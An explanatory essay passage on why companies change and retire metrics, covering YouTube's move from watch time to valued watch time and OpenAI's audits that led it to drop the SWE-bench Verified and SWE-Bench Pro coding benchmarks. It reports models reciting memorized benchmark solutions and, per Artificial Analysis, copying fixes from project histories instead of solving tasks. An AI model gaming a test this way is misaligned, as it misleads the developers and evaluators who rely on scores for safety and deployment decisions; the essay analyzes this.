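Viewers were watching about 4 billion hours a month when YouTube made that announcement, or roughly 130 million a day. The company set a goal of more than a billion hours a day by 2016, and YouTube's *You know what’s cool?* (2017) reports that it succeeded, so daily viewing grew more than sevenfold in about four years.

In 2016, the year of that deadline, YouTube changed its recommendation system to "focus on satisfaction", which it estimated from surveys, shares, likes and dislikes. It was moving the model objective away from watch time while still working toward a company target for watch time. A company can truthfully say that it has changed either its target or its model objective while leaving the other in place, as with Zuckerberg's statement about Meta's goals.

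*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reports that YouTube had introduced two new metrics in the previous two years, after several scandals over offensive and extreme videos. One measured all the time people spent on the site, including reading and writing comments. The other was "quality watch time", but the company hadn't settled on how to define quality. YouTube used such metrics to decide how to pay its staff and how to build its recommender. It declined to say whether it had abandoned plain watch time.

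YouTube has since described a metric called *valued watch time*, which counts only the time spent on videos that viewers would rate four or five stars out of five. Suppose viewers spend 1,000 minutes on one video and 700 on another, and people who would rate the video that highly account for 40% of the time on the first and 80% on the second. The second video has less watch time but more valued watch time, 560 minutes against 400.

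A model predicts how viewers who don't answer the surveys would rate videos, and YouTube checks its predictions against survey answers left out of its training data. This is a good test of whether the model predicts what people would say, but not of whether a high rating means a video was good for them.

Ratings are a particularly poor guide to extreme content, because the people who watch it tend to like it. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, told Bergen and Shaw about a channel that critics accused of promoting white supremacy. Its five latest videos had more than 30 times as many likes as dislikes. Viewers can also use ratings to protest. In December 2018, huge numbers of people clicked "dislike" on YouTube's own review of the year to complain about the company's policies.

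YouTube responded by giving other judgments priority over viewer satisfaction. Human evaluators rate videos for accuracy and potential harm, and a model uses their ratings to assess the rest of the site's videos. In 2019, YouTube began demoting "borderline" videos, which cut the time Americans spent watching recommended borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to by 70%. That figure doesn't measure whether YouTube had labeled the videos correctly.

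Search Engine Journal reported in 2025 that watch time remained important to YouTube's recommendations, alongside surveys and other feedback. In February 2026, at the Los Angeles trial over social media addiction, the plaintiff's lawyer questioned Goodrow about the billion-hour goal. According to Dawn, Goodrow replied, "YouTube is not designed to maximize time."

### OpenAI drops a coding benchmark

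AI companies measure and compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems. They publish the scores when they launch a model, and OpenAI also uses some of them in decisions about safety and deployment.

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. Each is a real fault or request from one of 12 open-source projects. The model receives a description and the code as it was before the fix, and passes if its solution satisfies hidden tests. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that OpenAI wanted to track how well its models could act on their own, which it treated as a potential danger. OpenAI chose the tasks from 1,699 candidates in an older benchmark, after three software engineers had independently reviewed each one.

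In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks were the reason for the slow progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task.

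The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. For example, one task required a function name that its description didn't mention. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for, and the other 5.1% had various faults. OpenAI chose tasks that a model had often failed, so these percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. The roughly 82 faulty tasks still make up 16.4% of its 500 tasks. If a model can't solve any of them legitimately, it can score at most about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

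The audit also found that models had seen some of the answers. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini recited one solution, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. The code is public, so it was probably in the models' training data.

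GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the industry's gain in the previous six months. That much of the score could have come from memory, though this doesn't prove that the gain did.

### A replacement that lasted less than five months

OpenAI recommended replacing the old benchmark with a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro. It had already tested whether models remembered SWE-Bench Pro's tasks, and found fewer and milder cases than with the old benchmark. No model could recite a complete solution. OpenAI audited the quality of the tasks only after recommending the benchmark.

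OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* gives the results of that audit. The share of the 731 public tasks that the best models could solve had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined those more closely, and a researcher made the final judgment that 200 were broken. Software engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken tasks. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The withdrawal came on July 8, 2026, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

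The faults could raise or lower scores. Some tests rejected correct solutions, as before, but others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass. At a pass rate of 80.3%, a model fails only about 144 tasks. If roughly 219 are broken, it must have passed at least 75 of those, and it's hard to know what those passes mean.

Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro. The Decoder reports that it had found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI had mainly tested SWE-Bench Pro for memorized answers, which was the right check for one of the old benchmark's faults. If it had also run the task audit before recommending SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement, it would probably have found the other problems.

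OpenAI has an interest in which benchmarks people use, since it competes on them. Still, it published examples from its own models as well as its rivals', and other researchers can inspect the public tasks. It named no successor in July, but asked for benchmarks with tasks that experienced developers write specifically for testing models, rather than tasks taken from existing projects.

### What makes a metric hard to retire

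A new metric has no history, so a company that changes its measure of success in March can't tell in April whether this year is better than last year. The easiest solution is to calculate the new metric for past dates, which uMetric can do if Uber stored the necessary data. This doesn't work for surveys, because a company can't go back and ask viewers in 2011 whether they liked a video. It can instead run both metrics side by side for a year before dropping the old one. For benchmarks, another compromise is to keep the old scores visible with a warning, as the research organization Epoch AI does on its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which labels the benchmark "Flawed".

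Bonuses can make a bad metric harder to retire. Suppose a manager at Amazon has spent six months adding product pages, and executives then decide that the number of pages doesn't matter. Paying the full bonus rewards work that filled a warehouse with unwanted goods, but refusing it punishes the manager for following instructions and gives them a reason to defend a bad metric next time. Bryar says Amazon didn't punish the team, but Commoncog's author couldn't find out how the change affected performance reviews. The author suspects that Amazon reduces the problem by paying employees partly in shares, whose value depends on the company's long-term results. The annual plan can also slow a correction, because top executives must formally approve any change to it.

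Paying employees in shares doesn't remove every bad incentive. At the Los Angeles trial, the plaintiff's lawyer pointed out that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price, and argued that he therefore profited when people used YouTube more.

A model trained on the old target is another obstacle because it shaped the data its replacement will learn from. When YouTube stopped maximizing views, its records contained many viewings of videos with misleading thumbnails and far fewer of videos the old system had rarely recommended. A new model could learn from those records that people abandon the misleading videos, but it would have to recommend the neglected ones to learn how long people would watch them.

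Metrics can also be inputs to other models. For example, Uber uses the ratio of requested trips to available drivers to estimate drivers' future earnings. If a committee corrected the definition of a requested trip, the earnings model would receive different numbers without having been retrained. It would be safer to give the corrected metric a new name and keep calculating the old one until engineers have retrained every model that uses it.
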